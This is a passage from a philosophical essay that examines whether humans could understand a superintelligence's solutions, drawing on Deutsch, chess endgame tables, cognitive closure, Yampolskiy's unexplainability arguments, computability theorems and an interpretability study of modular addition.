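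Whether or not the room understands, a person who worked through a superintelligence's program with pencil and paper could arrive at its solutions without learning why they are correct. If a colleague asked her what would happen if one condition were different, she could only run the program again. In *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, one contributor says that as a small child he could have learned the basic operations of logic, and so could have performed every step of a computation. But he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it, and if he had forgotten a piece he couldn't have worked it out again.

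People can also understand a thing that they can't compute. Another contributor mentions the Ackermann function, which takes two whole numbers and follows three rules:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1), if m is at least 1
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)), if both are at least 1

By these rules A(1, 1) is 3, but A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and A(5, 5) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A mathematician can understand the function very well and explain why its values grow so fast, even though she will never finish computing A(5, 5). Raising the first number by one means repeating the previous operation, so adding leads to multiplying and multiplying leads to taking powers.

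### The universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch defends a stronger claim than Bostrom's, which is that people can understand anything that anyone can. He was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The discussion quotes the relevant passages from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Set out in steps, his argument is this:

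1. The world is explicable. It has no realm that only superhuman minds could make sense of.
2. If another mind could understand something that we can't, it must be ahead of us either in speed and memory or in some quality that more speed and memory wouldn't give us.
3. Brains and computers are already universal in the computations they can perform, so people can make up any shortage of speed or memory with machines, as they have long done with pencil and paper.
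4. To say that we lack some further quality is just another way of saying that the world is not explicable, which contradicts the first step.

Therefore people can understand whatever can be understood, and a machine can be ahead of them only in speed and memory.

Deutsch expects the same of machines. He guesses that every true AI would be "a general-purpose explainer" and therefore a person. He thinks this ability arrives in one jump, which leaves no higher level for a superintelligence to reach.

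Deutsch distinguishes computing from explaining, which gives him an answer to the objection that the Chinese room refutes step 3. The objection is that the man in the room has a universal repertoire but understands nothing. Computers have been universal for decades, yet Deutsch thinks no one has built a machine that can explain things. On his view, an explainer has to create explanations by making conjectures and criticising them, and the man in the room does neither.

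The answer is good, but it weakens the argument. If explaining is more than computing, the universality of computation doesn't show that people can explain everything, and the argument depends mostly on step 4. That step relies on an ambiguity in "explicable". A theory might be explicable to some possible mind without being explicable to a human one. Deutsch says that believing in such a theory is tantamount to believing in the supernatural. But a superintelligence would be a physical machine, and there would be nothing supernatural about a theory that it could grasp and we couldn't. His complaint is fair against somebody who insists, without evidence, that a particular subject is beyond us, but it doesn't prove that no such subject exists. One contributor to the discussion adds that people would have trouble finding out whether one exists, because no human could think of it.

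Deutsch's best evidence comes from history. Deutsch (2019) writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that our ancestors were barely people for most of the species' existence, and that this was not because their brains were inadequate. If he is right, their brains could have coped with much of modern physics, but they lacked the knowledge that had to come first. An alien who watched them for 50,000 years might well have concluded that they had reached their limit. So if a machine's solution baffles everybody today, that is little evidence that it always will.

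Deutsch's view is hard to test. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked him whether people who struggle with far simpler tasks could ever explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage and would need better hardware, but that if the group made up 24% of the population, the problem was definitely software. In the same answer, he said we don't know enough about the brain yet. If every failure by a healthy person is attributed to missing software, no such failure can count as evidence of a hardware limit.

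Another version of the argument, from an internet forum, makes the conclusion nearly true by definition. It holds that an output isn't a superior solution if the machine couldn't explain it even to a person with enough time and background. On this view, a mathematician whose proof no colleague can follow has only failed to communicate a proof. This has some appeal for proofs, since one purpose of a proof is to convince other people. It fails for most other solutions, which can work even if nobody can explain them. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though researchers still argue about how they produce unconsciousness. A drug from a superintelligence could likewise cure people even if nobody could explain how it worked.

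### How many steps there is time for

Deutsch's third step is about what people can do in principle. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that philosophers should pay far more attention to how many steps a task takes, because a procedure that is certain to finish can still need more steps than could ever be carried out in the universe. The Ackermann function is an extreme case, but some ordinary tasks have the same problem.

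Van Emden and Vellino make this complaint about the Chinese room. They consider a simplified version in which the man has no rules and just looks up a suitable reply in a library that covers every possible message. Suppose that a message, together with the relevant parts of the conversation so far, is 50 words long, and that the speakers use only 1,024 different words. There are then 1,024⁵⁰, or 2⁵⁰⁰, possible sequences, which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Most of those sequences are nonsense, so Van Emden and Vellino assume that text is three-quarters redundant and divide the total by four.

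That last step is a mistake. Redundancy of three-quarters means that each message could be shortened to a quarter of its length, which reduces the exponent from 500 to 125. The library then needs about 4 × 10³⁷ entries, fewer than the particles in the universe but still far more than anybody could write or store. The conclusion still holds, because a conversation of 110 words would require more than 10⁸⁰ entries, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any system that really holds a conversation must therefore use a more compact method than looking up replies.

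A recent example gives an idea of the volume of work that a machine can leave behind. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to a famous problem about the motion of fluids. About 10,000 copies of an AI system worked on it at once for 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing roughly 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Assume that a token is worth three-quarters of a word and that a person reads 250 words a minute:

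130 billion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 390 million minutes ≈ 740 years

One person reading at normal speed would need 740 years without sleep to read what the machines wrote. To keep up as they worked, that person would have had to read about 74,000 times faster. Repeating the computation by hand, as in Bostrom's scrap-paper example, would take even longer. If each token took a trillion additions and multiplications, a plausible figure for a large network, a person doing one per second would need around 300,000 times the present age of the universe.

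An organisation of ten thousand people could divide up the whole record and read it in 27 days of continuous reading, or under three months of eight-hour days. But each person would have read only one ten-thousandth of it, and they would have to rely on one another's summaries to put the argument together. They might all miss an idea spread across a thousand of the pieces.

Reading all 130 billion tokens would also waste most of a reader's time, because a record like this includes failed attempts and messages about who should try what next. The finished manuscript has 166 pages, according to The Rundown AI. At 400 words a page, someone could read it aloud in a day, but hardly anyone would understand it, because that takes years of training in the right part of mathematics. Faster reading would help people search the record for the place where an idea first appeared, but it would do much less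 for someone who couldn't follow a step in the manuscript.

### Chess endings with nothing left to find out

Chess is a good test of how much complete information helps people. An endgame table lists every possible position with a particular set of pieces and records whether White can force a win from each one, and in how many moves. To find the best move, a player looks up the positions that her legal moves would lead to and chooses the one with the quickest win. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes how Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories built such a table for king and queen against king and rook by working backwards. The computer starts with positions whose outcome is already settled, finds the positions that lead to them, and repeats this until it has covered all four million.

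The longest wins in these tables are far beyond what anyone had worked out by hand. A queen needs up to 31 moves to beat a rook, two bishops up to 66 to beat a knight, and a queen up to 71 to beat two bishops. Computers have since solved every ending with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings, and some of those wins take more than 500 moves. Strong players who go through these wins often can't say what most of the moves are for.

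Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI research, saw a demonstration of the problem in Toronto in 1977. The former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day played the queen against Thompson's table, which defended with the rook. The queen wins from nearly every starting position, and masters can normally beat any human defender. Berliner and Day tried repeatedly but couldn't win. They wanted to know the ideas behind the defence. The program had "no conceptual interface," as Michie put it, and Thompson couldn't explain the defence either, because the table contained only moves.

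Practice did help. The American grandmaster Walter Browne soon afterwards bet that he could beat the table, and lost. He then studied the ending and tried again from another position. This time he won, capturing the rook on the fiftieth move, the last one the rules allowed, though a perfect player would have needed far fewer moves.

Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can both understand and use. Two ways of playing the queen ending perfectly lie outside it:

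- One program contains only the rules of chess and searches through all the moves and replies to the end of the game. A person can easily understand how it works and confirm that it is correct. She can't carry it out herself, because she would lose track after a few moves.
- The other program is the table. Anybody can use it like a telephone directory, but an entry gives no reason for its move, and the move may look wrong even to a master.

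Some programs fall between these extremes. They sort positions into types and attach a plan to each type, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. They play just as well, and a person can follow them. What someone can understand therefore depends partly on how a machine stores its knowledge. A superintelligence might be able to present a solution intelligibly and still produce the equivalent of a table.

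Van Emden and Vellino offer a reason for optimism. A pure search uses a lot of computing time and a table uses a lot of memory, so the most efficient program for a task tends to fall between the two and contain something like concepts. But they concede that this advantage has disappeared for the queen ending, because every computer now on sale can hold the table. The same could happen with a superintelligence. The more memory it had, the less it would gain from condensing what it knew into concepts, and people would lose a convenient source of explanations.

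Michie's concern was practical. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens used computers to control a mill that rolled hot slabs into thin sheet, and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators could see everything the mill did, but they couldn't make sense of it under computer control, and so couldn't supervise it. At first they were tempted to intervene when the computer was doing the job better than they could. After they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they were needed.

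The clearest attempt to learn from a table concerned two bishops against a knight. Chess writers had long held that the knight's side could draw by setting up a defensive position named after the nineteenth-century analysts Kling and Horwitz. In 1983, Thompson's table of about 121 million positions showed that the bishops win even against this defence. John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, studied the table at length, divided one of the longest wins into five phases and published descriptions of how to win. Researchers then tested how well he could play the ending himself. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call him the world's foremost endgame scholar and report that he could not master the whole ending, but had achieved "at least partial mastery".

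Roycroft was one man working on one ending, so his result can't settle much by itself. It fits badly with the strong reading of premise 4, on which people would not understand even a little. He could name the phases of the win and explain what each was meant to achieve, which he could not have learned from any book a few years earlier. His result fits better with the weaker reading, because even with complete information and plenty of time he did not master everything in the table.

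The endgame of queen against two bishops looked harder still. Roycroft sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves, the longest in the table, and asked them to describe its main features or divide it into phases. Only three answered, and all three asked for their comments to be kept private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the others had been awed by the difficulty. They may have been, but grandmasters are busy and the letter asked for a lot of unpaid work, so their silence is weak evidence.

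Michie and Hayes-Michie used the term "ultra-complex domain" for a problem so complicated that experts have no useful concepts for it and couldn't construct any on their own. This comes close to premise 4, but they didn't think such problems were permanently beyond human understanding. They hoped a computer could work through the raw table, invent the missing concepts and teach them to a human expert.

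Their first trial used a much easier problem. A program called CIGOL had to learn which positions with two kings and a rook are illegal, given only the squares the pieces stood on. A user showed it two positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other. In both, the white king was on the c-file (the third column of the board), the black king was on the d-file beside it, and the rook was in the corner at h1. CIGOL first suggested that every position with the kings on those files and the rook on that square was illegal, and the user rejected this. It then suggested that such positions were illegal when a certain relation held between the rows of the two kings. It had found this relation in the examples, where the rows were 4 and 5 in one case and 5 and 6 in the other, and had labelled it "p39". When it asked for a name for p39, the user typed "adjacent".

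The program had turned raw positions into a concept that a person could use, which is what Berliner and Day had wanted from Thompson's table. But the user recognised p39 because he already knew what "adjacent" meant. In an ultra-complex domain, no player would have a word for the relation, and the user would have to learn it from examples, as chess grandmasters have more recently tried to do with concepts taken from the program AlphaZero.

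## Whether some solutions lie beyond human thought altogether

The user who supplied the word "adjacent" for CIGOL already had the idea and only needed to recognise it, but someone who lacked the idea behind a machine's solution would have to form it first. Premise 4 implies that no human could ever form the ideas behind some solutions, because of how human minds form ideas and not just because the solutions take too many steps.

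### What cognitive closure means

Philosophers call this condition cognitive closure. The usual definition, from Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), is that a type of mind is closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't form the concept of an electron. Electrons still exist, and people can think about them, so closure is a limitation of a particular kind of mind and doesn't make the thing itself mysterious.

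McGinn credits the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor with similar views. Chomsky separates problems, which people could in principle solve, from mysteries, which human minds are not equipped to solve. He thinks that having any abilities also means having limits. The genes that make an embryo grow arms also stop it from growing wings, and a mind built to learn some things easily will be badly suited to learning others. Fodor uses the term "epistemic boundedness" for the limits that a mind's own structure places on which thoughts it can have.

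*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) sets three conditions for a claim of closure. First, the limit must come from the mind. Our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because an alien of any intelligence would face the same limit. Second, the limit must hold in principle, so a shortage of time or money doesn't count. Third, it must be complete, meaning that people could never have a true theory of the thing. Premise 4 is therefore a claim of closure only on its strong reading, on which people couldn't reach even a low degree of understanding, rather than merely missing some of the details.

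### Discovering an idea, following it and finding it intuitive

Chomsky's illustration is a maze in which the way out is to turn right at every fork whose number is prime. Rats can learn simple patterns, but no rat will ever learn this one. Many people would also fail if they had to work out the pattern as they walked, but they could follow it if you told them the rule. Someone who doesn't know what a prime number is can learn in a few minutes.

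A superintelligence would discover ideas for us, so the question is whether people could follow them once told. They might follow an idea and still find it bizarre. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, which people often describe as being in two places at once. Physicists can't picture this, but they can calculate what a particle will do and say how the result would change if they altered the experiment. They pass the what-if test for understanding without feeling that the theory makes sense.

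Vlerick and Boudry use "representational closure" to mean that a mind is unable in principle to produce the true theory of something, and "psychological closure" to mean that it is unable in principle to grasp that theory intuitively. They argue that psychological closure does not imply representational closure. They quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that people once found it absurd that the earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill a person and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

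Vlerick and Boudry are right about intuition, but their notion of psychological closure doesn't distinguish the feeling that a theory makes sense from a correct understanding of its content. A historian can have that understanding of Ptolemy's astronomy, even though it is false. A physicist can manage without the feeling, but without the understanding she would merely have a copy of the theory, like Otto with a proof in his notebook that he couldn't follow. A superintelligence could put everybody in that position by printing out a true theory that nobody could follow, so their argument doesn't guarantee that people could understand whatever a superintelligence gave them.

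### The argument from animals

Most people who believe in closure start from a comparison with other species:

1. The brains of other animals evolved to deal with a limited range of tasks, and some truths are closed to them.
2. The human brain evolved in the same way and differs from theirs only in degree.
3. Nothing guarantees that every truth about the world is within the range of a brain that evolved like this.

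Therefore some truths are probably closed to people too.

The first and third premises are hard to deny. The second is more doubtful, because brains that differ only in degree can differ greatly in what they can learn. People can use language to say things nobody has said before, and they can write down what they learn for others to build on. Deutsch's claim that people can explain anything explicable amounts to saying that our ancestors crossed a threshold no other animal has reached. Someone who rejects that claim can still doubt that we can learn much about our limits from a dog's.

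The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that the animals used to illustrate cognitive closure aren't examples of understanding a question but being unable to grasp its answer. A dog isn't puzzled by electrons, because it can't ask what matter is made of. People can ask the questions that McGinn thinks they will never answer, and they can understand many of the proposed answers.

McGinn reasonably replies that such a mind is at least conceivable. He describes a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume believed human ideas to be. It could not form the idea of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It could watch water freeze and wonder why, but it could never understand the explanation, which depends on things too small to see.

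Thomas Nagel gives a more realistic example in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. Nagel asks us to imagine a species of such people. They could talk and investigate the world, and they might conclude that nothing exists beyond what they can conceive of. They would be wrong, even if nobody cleverer existed to tell them so. Nagel thinks we are probably in their position. He was arguing partly against Donald Davidson, who doubted that we can make sense of thoughts that no one could translate into our language.

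Nagel's example answers Dennett well, because nine-year-olds ask many questions. But it supports the weak reading of premise 4 better than the strong one. A nine-year-old can learn that moving a magnet through a coil of wire makes a current flow, and that the current stops when the magnet stops. That is a small part of what Maxwell's equations describe, and she can use it to predict what will happen with a different magnet, so her mind isn't completely closed to the subject.

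Dennett's objection also covers only the questions that people can pose. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that "we can't imagine tasks that are outside of our comprehension", which is why our own minds seem general to us. An engineer might ask a superintelligence for a battery that holds twice as much energy. She understands the request, but the answer could depend on an idea she would never have thought to ask about. The comparison with animals is a reason to take this possibility seriously, but it provides no way to estimate how often this would happen and no example of a solution that people couldn't understand.

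### McGinn's example

McGinn offers the explanation of consciousness as a candidate for a solution beyond human thought. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences, but argues that people can't discover it by either of the routes open to them. The first is introspection, which lets you notice a pain but not how the pain depends on your brain. The second is studying the brain from outside. McGinn thinks the concepts people form this way will always describe more matter arranged in space, because they extend what we perceive, and that no such concept could explain an experience.

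McGinn adds an argument about bats, which find their way by listening for echoes. A complete theory of consciousness would explain what a bat experiences when it does this, so anyone who understood the theory would know what the experience is like. McGinn thinks people can't know this because they have never had the experience.

Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn's evidence, especially in his later book *Problems in Philosophy*, consists mostly of his own bewilderment. He describes how the head spins when one thinks about mind and matter, but says almost nothing about neurons or brain research. This shows psychological closure at most. To establish the stronger kind of closure, he would have to show that the answer is closed to all possible future science.

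Their criticism is less fair to the 1989 paper, which does contain an argument about where human concepts come from. The weak point of that argument is the claim that our theories can't get very far from what we perceive. Physicists work with curved spacetime and quantum states, which resemble nothing anyone has perceived, and McGinn accepts that people can grasp modern physics. He also concedes that John Locke now seems to have been wrong when he made a similar argument in the seventeenth century. Locke argued that the true science of matter would always be beyond us, because our ideas of matter come from the senses.

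Vlerick and Boudry say only that McGinn's argument fails, which seems correct. They don't claim to have shown that the human mind can understand everything. Even if McGinn were right about consciousness, a new battery or drug would seldom depend on an explanation of it.

### What a mind can do with tools

McGinn's definition refers to the concept-forming procedures available to a mind. Its implications for humans depend heavily on whether these procedures include pencils, computers and colleagues. Vlerick and Boudry, in later work with the physicist Taner Edis, argued that such aids should count. People have always got around the limits of their brains with notation, instruments and the division of labour, and these can be combined in endless new ways. Anyone who claims that a subject is closed to us would therefore have to show that no combination of them could ever help.

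Notation lets people reason about spaces they can't picture. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but we can count its corners. A square has 4 and an ordinary cube has 8, because each new dimension doubles the number, so a four-dimensional cube has 16 and a five-dimensional one has 32. To find the distance between two points in any number of dimensions, you square the difference in each direction, add the squares and take the square root. Mathematicians answer what-if questions about such spaces every day, although the AI researcher François Chollet has written that humans are effectively unable to handle four or more dimensions.

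Chollet's remark appears in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), in which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that human intelligence is not general. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn anything that any other agent can learn. His examples of tasks that no unaided person could learn include telling from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke and working out a password from the sound of typing, both of which programs can already do.

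He also quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's, in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its roughly one million fibres in a random order. LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image.

Yampolskiy is probably right, but seeing is a skill, and people can understand how a skill works without having it. An engineer could record which fibres tend to be active together, infer that they carry neighbouring parts of the picture, and have a computer put the picture back in order. She would understand what had gone wrong. Likewise, a doctor can understand that smoking damages blood vessels in the eye without being able to spot a smoker from a photograph of the eye. Yampolskiy restricts his claim to people without computers, so his examples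 don't establish a limit for people who have them.

Tools make it much harder to prove that something is beyond humanity's understanding. But they don't ensure that any one person will understand it, since a computer can give an answer without the reason for it, and a team can divide up a theory so that no member understands the whole.

### Do theorems about computation show a limit?

Yampolskiy's earlier paper, *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), makes the most direct argument that people could never understand a superintelligence. He defines a decision as unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. He uses "incomprehensibility" to mean that no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

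These standards are very demanding. Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists only the two most important facts omits 98 others that also contributed, while a complete one, including the weights, would be useful to nobody. But most human explanations leave things out too. Suppose an applicant learns, correctly, that the network rejected her because of her debts and would have approved her if they had been half as large. She understands something true about the decision, even though she can't reconstruct all of it.

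Yampolskiy compares simplifying an AI's solution for humans to telling a five-year-old that a baby grows from a seed from the father and an egg from the mother. He considers such answers greatly oversimplified, and they are, but the child still learns correctly that a baby needs both parents. The more serious problem is that she would be just as satisfied to hear that a stork brought the baby. Likewise, people who need a simplified explanation of an AI's solution may not be able to tell whether the explanation is honest.

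Yampolskiy uses automata theory to argue that people and a superintelligence differ in kind. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can't check whether every opening bracket in a text of unlimited length has a matching closing bracket, because it eventually runs out of states to count with. A machine that can add to its memory without limit can do this check. Computer scientists have proved a series of similar results, in which each class of machine can do things that the class below it cannot. He argues that people are in a lower class than a superintelligence.

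The theorems are sound, but nobody has shown that they apply here. A person with enough paper can match brackets to any depth. A superintelligence would also have a finite memory, which would eventually run out. Yampolskiy compares the seven or so items a person can keep in mind with a machine's trillion, and says the machine's memory would seem infinite to us. But he concedes that people may theoretically be in the same class, "given infinite time". That concession makes the limit a practical one, however severe, and premise 4 requires more than a practical limit.

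He also predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score only ranks a person relative to other people, and nobody has found a way to measure the IQ that an idea requires.

Yampolskiy's last argument uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, some true statements have no proof. Yampolskiy proposes to match each decision of an AI with a mathematical statement and each explanation with a proof, and he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

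He admits that this matching need not preserve the meaning of the decisions, which is enough to undermine the argument. Anyone could number all possible mortgage decisions and pair them with statements of arithmetic. If the approval of Mrs Jones's mortgage were paired with an unprovable statement, she could still learn that the bank approved it because she has a high income and no debts. The limit would also apply to the machine, because a superintelligence can't find a proof in a given system if none exists there. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't put the machine's reasons out of human reach while leaving them available to the machine.

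### A mind that tries to understand itself

*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Arthur Charlesworth, 2019) asks whether humans could ever fully comprehend human thinking. Its standard for comprehension comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who held that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer by writing it as an algorithm.

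His theorem applies to any agent, which he defines simply as a function that gives numbers as answers to some or all numbers. The numbers can encode questions and answers of any sort, and only the first answer to each question counts. At least one of two things is true of every agent:

- No computer program can accurately reproduce its answers.
- There is a particular program about which the agent cannot correctly say whether it will ever stop running.

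The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a program reproduces all the answers of a woman called Ann. We can use it to build a second program, D, which first finds out how Ann would answer the question "Will D ever stop?" D then runs forever if her answer is yes and stops at once if it is no, so either answer is wrong. If she never answers, D waits forever, and she has failed to say that it never stops.

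Gödel and others had tried to prove a similar result for human minds, but their arguments assumed that people never contradict themselves. Charlesworth's theorem doesn't require that assumption. It holds for people who make mistakes, for groups who work together without outside help, and even for a rock, which gives no answers.

The theorem shows much less about understanding. Ann could know a simulation of her own mind very well, predict most of what it would do and explain why, and still get the question about D wrong. Her colleague Ben might easily get it right, since he could wait to hear her answer and then see what D did. A superintelligence that runs on a computer would have the same kind of blind spot about itself. So the theorem shows that an agent can't answer every question about an accurate copy of itself. This can count as a failure of full comprehension, but it doesn't mean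 that the agent understands nothing.

The theorem doesn't establish whether people could understand a mind better than their own. Charlesworth remarks that it might not be surprising if a group of people couldn't understand an AI superior to them, but he doesn't offer this as a theorem. Yampolskiy cites an earlier result of Charlesworth's, the Comprehensibility Theorem, and infers that a system that doesn't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself. That doesn't follow, because a machine that can't predict whether one peculiar program will stop may still be able to explain why its bridge design will stand up.

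### A limit set by energy

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Xiu Li, 2026), a preprint from the technology company ByteDance, proposes on physical grounds that every thinker has an "intelligence horizon" fixed by how much energy it can use. The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which gives the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. A brain or machine with a limited power supply can therefore erase only so many bits per second, a budget Li calls B.

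The definition also uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. A change from one state to the next lies within a thinker's horizon if the shortest program that computes the second from the first, given any action taken, is no longer than B. Li's example of something outside the human horizon is the movement of a trillion molecules. A superintelligence with a much larger budget could know this movement directly, while we could only watch it as an opaque process.

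Li describes the limit as something that the paper proves, but it enters the argument as a postulate. The numbers also don't support it. Landauer's minimum at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, and Li puts the brain's power at about 20 watts:

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Estimates of deliberate human thought run from a few bits to a few tens of bits per second, so the brain's budget doesn't limit it. The budget is even large enough for the molecules. If each molecule needs six 64-bit numbers for its position and velocity, a trillion of them need about 4 × 10¹⁴ bits, which the budget would cover more than 15 million times a second.

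A second problem with the example is that Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length, not its running time. If the molecules follow fixed laws, a short program containing those laws can compute the molecules' next positions from their present ones. By Li's definition, their movement is therefore well inside the human horizon, even though people lack the time and memory to carry out the computation.

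Li's evidence from AI is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a mistake and later recognised as decisive. Li concludes that people can confirm that such a machine has succeeded but will never know why, and calls this "Check-but-never-Know". One game is weak evidence for a permanent limit, and the experts' change of mind suggests that they came to understand part of what the move had achieved.

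Li states the condition under which the conclusion does follow. The strategy must be irreducible, meaning that nobody could break it into steps small enough for a person to understand. But Li gives no reason to think that AlphaGo's strategy, or any other useful one, is irreducible.

### Rules that nobody can summarise

Irreducible rules exist. For example, three switches control two lamps. Lamp A is on when an odd number of switches are up, whereas a coin toss decided whether lamp B is on for each setting of the switches.

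| Switches up | Lamp A | Lamp B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | On |
| 1 | On | On |
| 2 | On | Off |
| 3 | On | On |
| 1 and 2 | Off | Off |
| 1 and 3 | Off | Off |
| 2 and 3 | Off | On |
| 1, 2 and 3 | On | Off |

With only eight rows in the table, the results for either lamp are easy to memorise. With twenty switches, the table has 1,048,576 rows. The rule for lamp A still takes one short sentence, but the coin tosses for lamp B fill a book, and there is almost certainly no shorter way to write them down.

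Some tables have no summary, and we can prove this by counting. If you write 1 for on and 0 for off, each lamp in the small table becomes a string of eight digits, and there are 256 possible strings. Only 255 strings are shorter, including the empty one, which is too few to give each table its own summary. With twenty switches, a table has about a million digits, and fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten.

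Someone who wants to know what lamp B will do has to look up the setting. The only reason she can give for the lamp being on is that a coin came down that way. A superintelligence might have memorised the whole table, but it would have no deeper reason to give. An incompressible rule is therefore a poor example of the gap between human and superintelligent understanding, because it contains nothing that a superintelligence could understand and a human couldn't.

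Yampolskiy uses the same counting argument to support his claim that some decisions can't be explained. The argument proves that some strings can't be compressed, but he would also have to show that the decisions people want from a superintelligence correspond to such strings. There is good reason to think most don't. A machine that had seen half the settings of lamp B would do no better than chance on the other half. Li, citing the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, points out that nothing can learn from examples unless they have some regularity. So if a machine has learned to design drugs that work in patients it has never seen, its method must have a shorter description than a list of every patient and result.

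The details of a solution can be arbitrary even when the reason it works is simple. Some useful things, such as a telephone directory or the combination of a safe, are nearly incompressible. If a superintelligence found a forty-digit combination, nobody could say why the seventeenth digit was a 4, except that the owner had set it that way. But people would understand why the number opened the safe and what would happen if they changed a digit.

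A short description does not guarantee understanding, though. The rules of chess and an instruction to work backwards are enough to generate every entry in the endgame tables that baffled strong chess players.

The hardest case would be a solution that is much shorter than a list of all its results but still far too long for anyone to take in. A treatment for a disease might depend on ten thousand genes, each of which changes the effects of many others. A biologist could understand any small group of them and predict what would happen if she switched one off. But perhaps she couldn't grasp any account of the whole unless it left out something important. She could understand each idea in the account, so this wouldn't be closure in McGinn's sense. That distinction wouldn't help a patient decide whether to take the treatment, though.

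Yampolskiy argues that an AI could avoid such solutions by choosing only ones it can explain, but would then sometimes have to give up the best one. He thinks this restriction should be discouraged because it may make the AI less safe. He is right that it could have a downside, but how large depends on how much worse the best explainable solution is. If a treatment that used twelve genes worked almost as well as the one that used ten thousand, many doctors would have good reason to prefer it, since they could tell when it was likely to go wrong.

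## Reading a machine's reasoning from the inside

A doctor who chose the twelve-gene treatment because she could follow the explanation would still be relying on a text that the machine wrote, so she might reasonably want someone to compare that text with the computation behind it. Under Premise 2, only outputs and records reach us, but a neural network's record can include every number in the computation, and the difficulty is working out what those numbers do.

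### When a process counts as opaque

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially epistemically opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Study can remove the first kind of opacity but not the second, so anyone who thinks humans will never be able to follow the machine's reasoning has to argue that it is essentially opaque to them.

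Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, such as climate models, which he thought were opaque because they involve so many steps. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that the definition doesn't settle which elements are relevant. Nobody could know every addition and multiplication, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to. Larger stages, such as working out the state of the atmosphere at a given time, clearly matter, but a scientist can examine them.

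Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a clearer test, by which a computation is opaque if people can't check its steps by hand. Beisbart thinks this is still too narrow because it leaves out understanding. He defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its results arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also treats opacity as a matter of degree.

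Whether neural networks are opaque by nature depends on the definition of opacity. A large network will always be opaque on Durán and Formanek's test, because nobody will ever check its arithmetic by hand. It may not stay opaque on Beisbart's definition, because someone could still find a good description of what the arithmetic achieves. Networks start from a worse position than simulations. The programmers of a climate model know which equations it is meant to solve, but researchers have to discover the method that a network's weights carry out, because nobody chose it.

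### A network that adds with sines and cosines

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out one such method in unusual detail. They trained a small network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count restarts at twelve. The network's count restarted at 113, so the right answer to 50 + 80 was 17.

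There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. At first it memorised those answers and did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get almost all the other pairs right. By then its weights had to contain a general method, which turned out to be based on trigonometry.

The idea is easiest to see on a clock. Each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Adding the angles gives 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, which fix a point on the circle. It then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

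- cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
- sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 9 and 5 on the clock, these give:

- cosine: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sine: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

Those are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.

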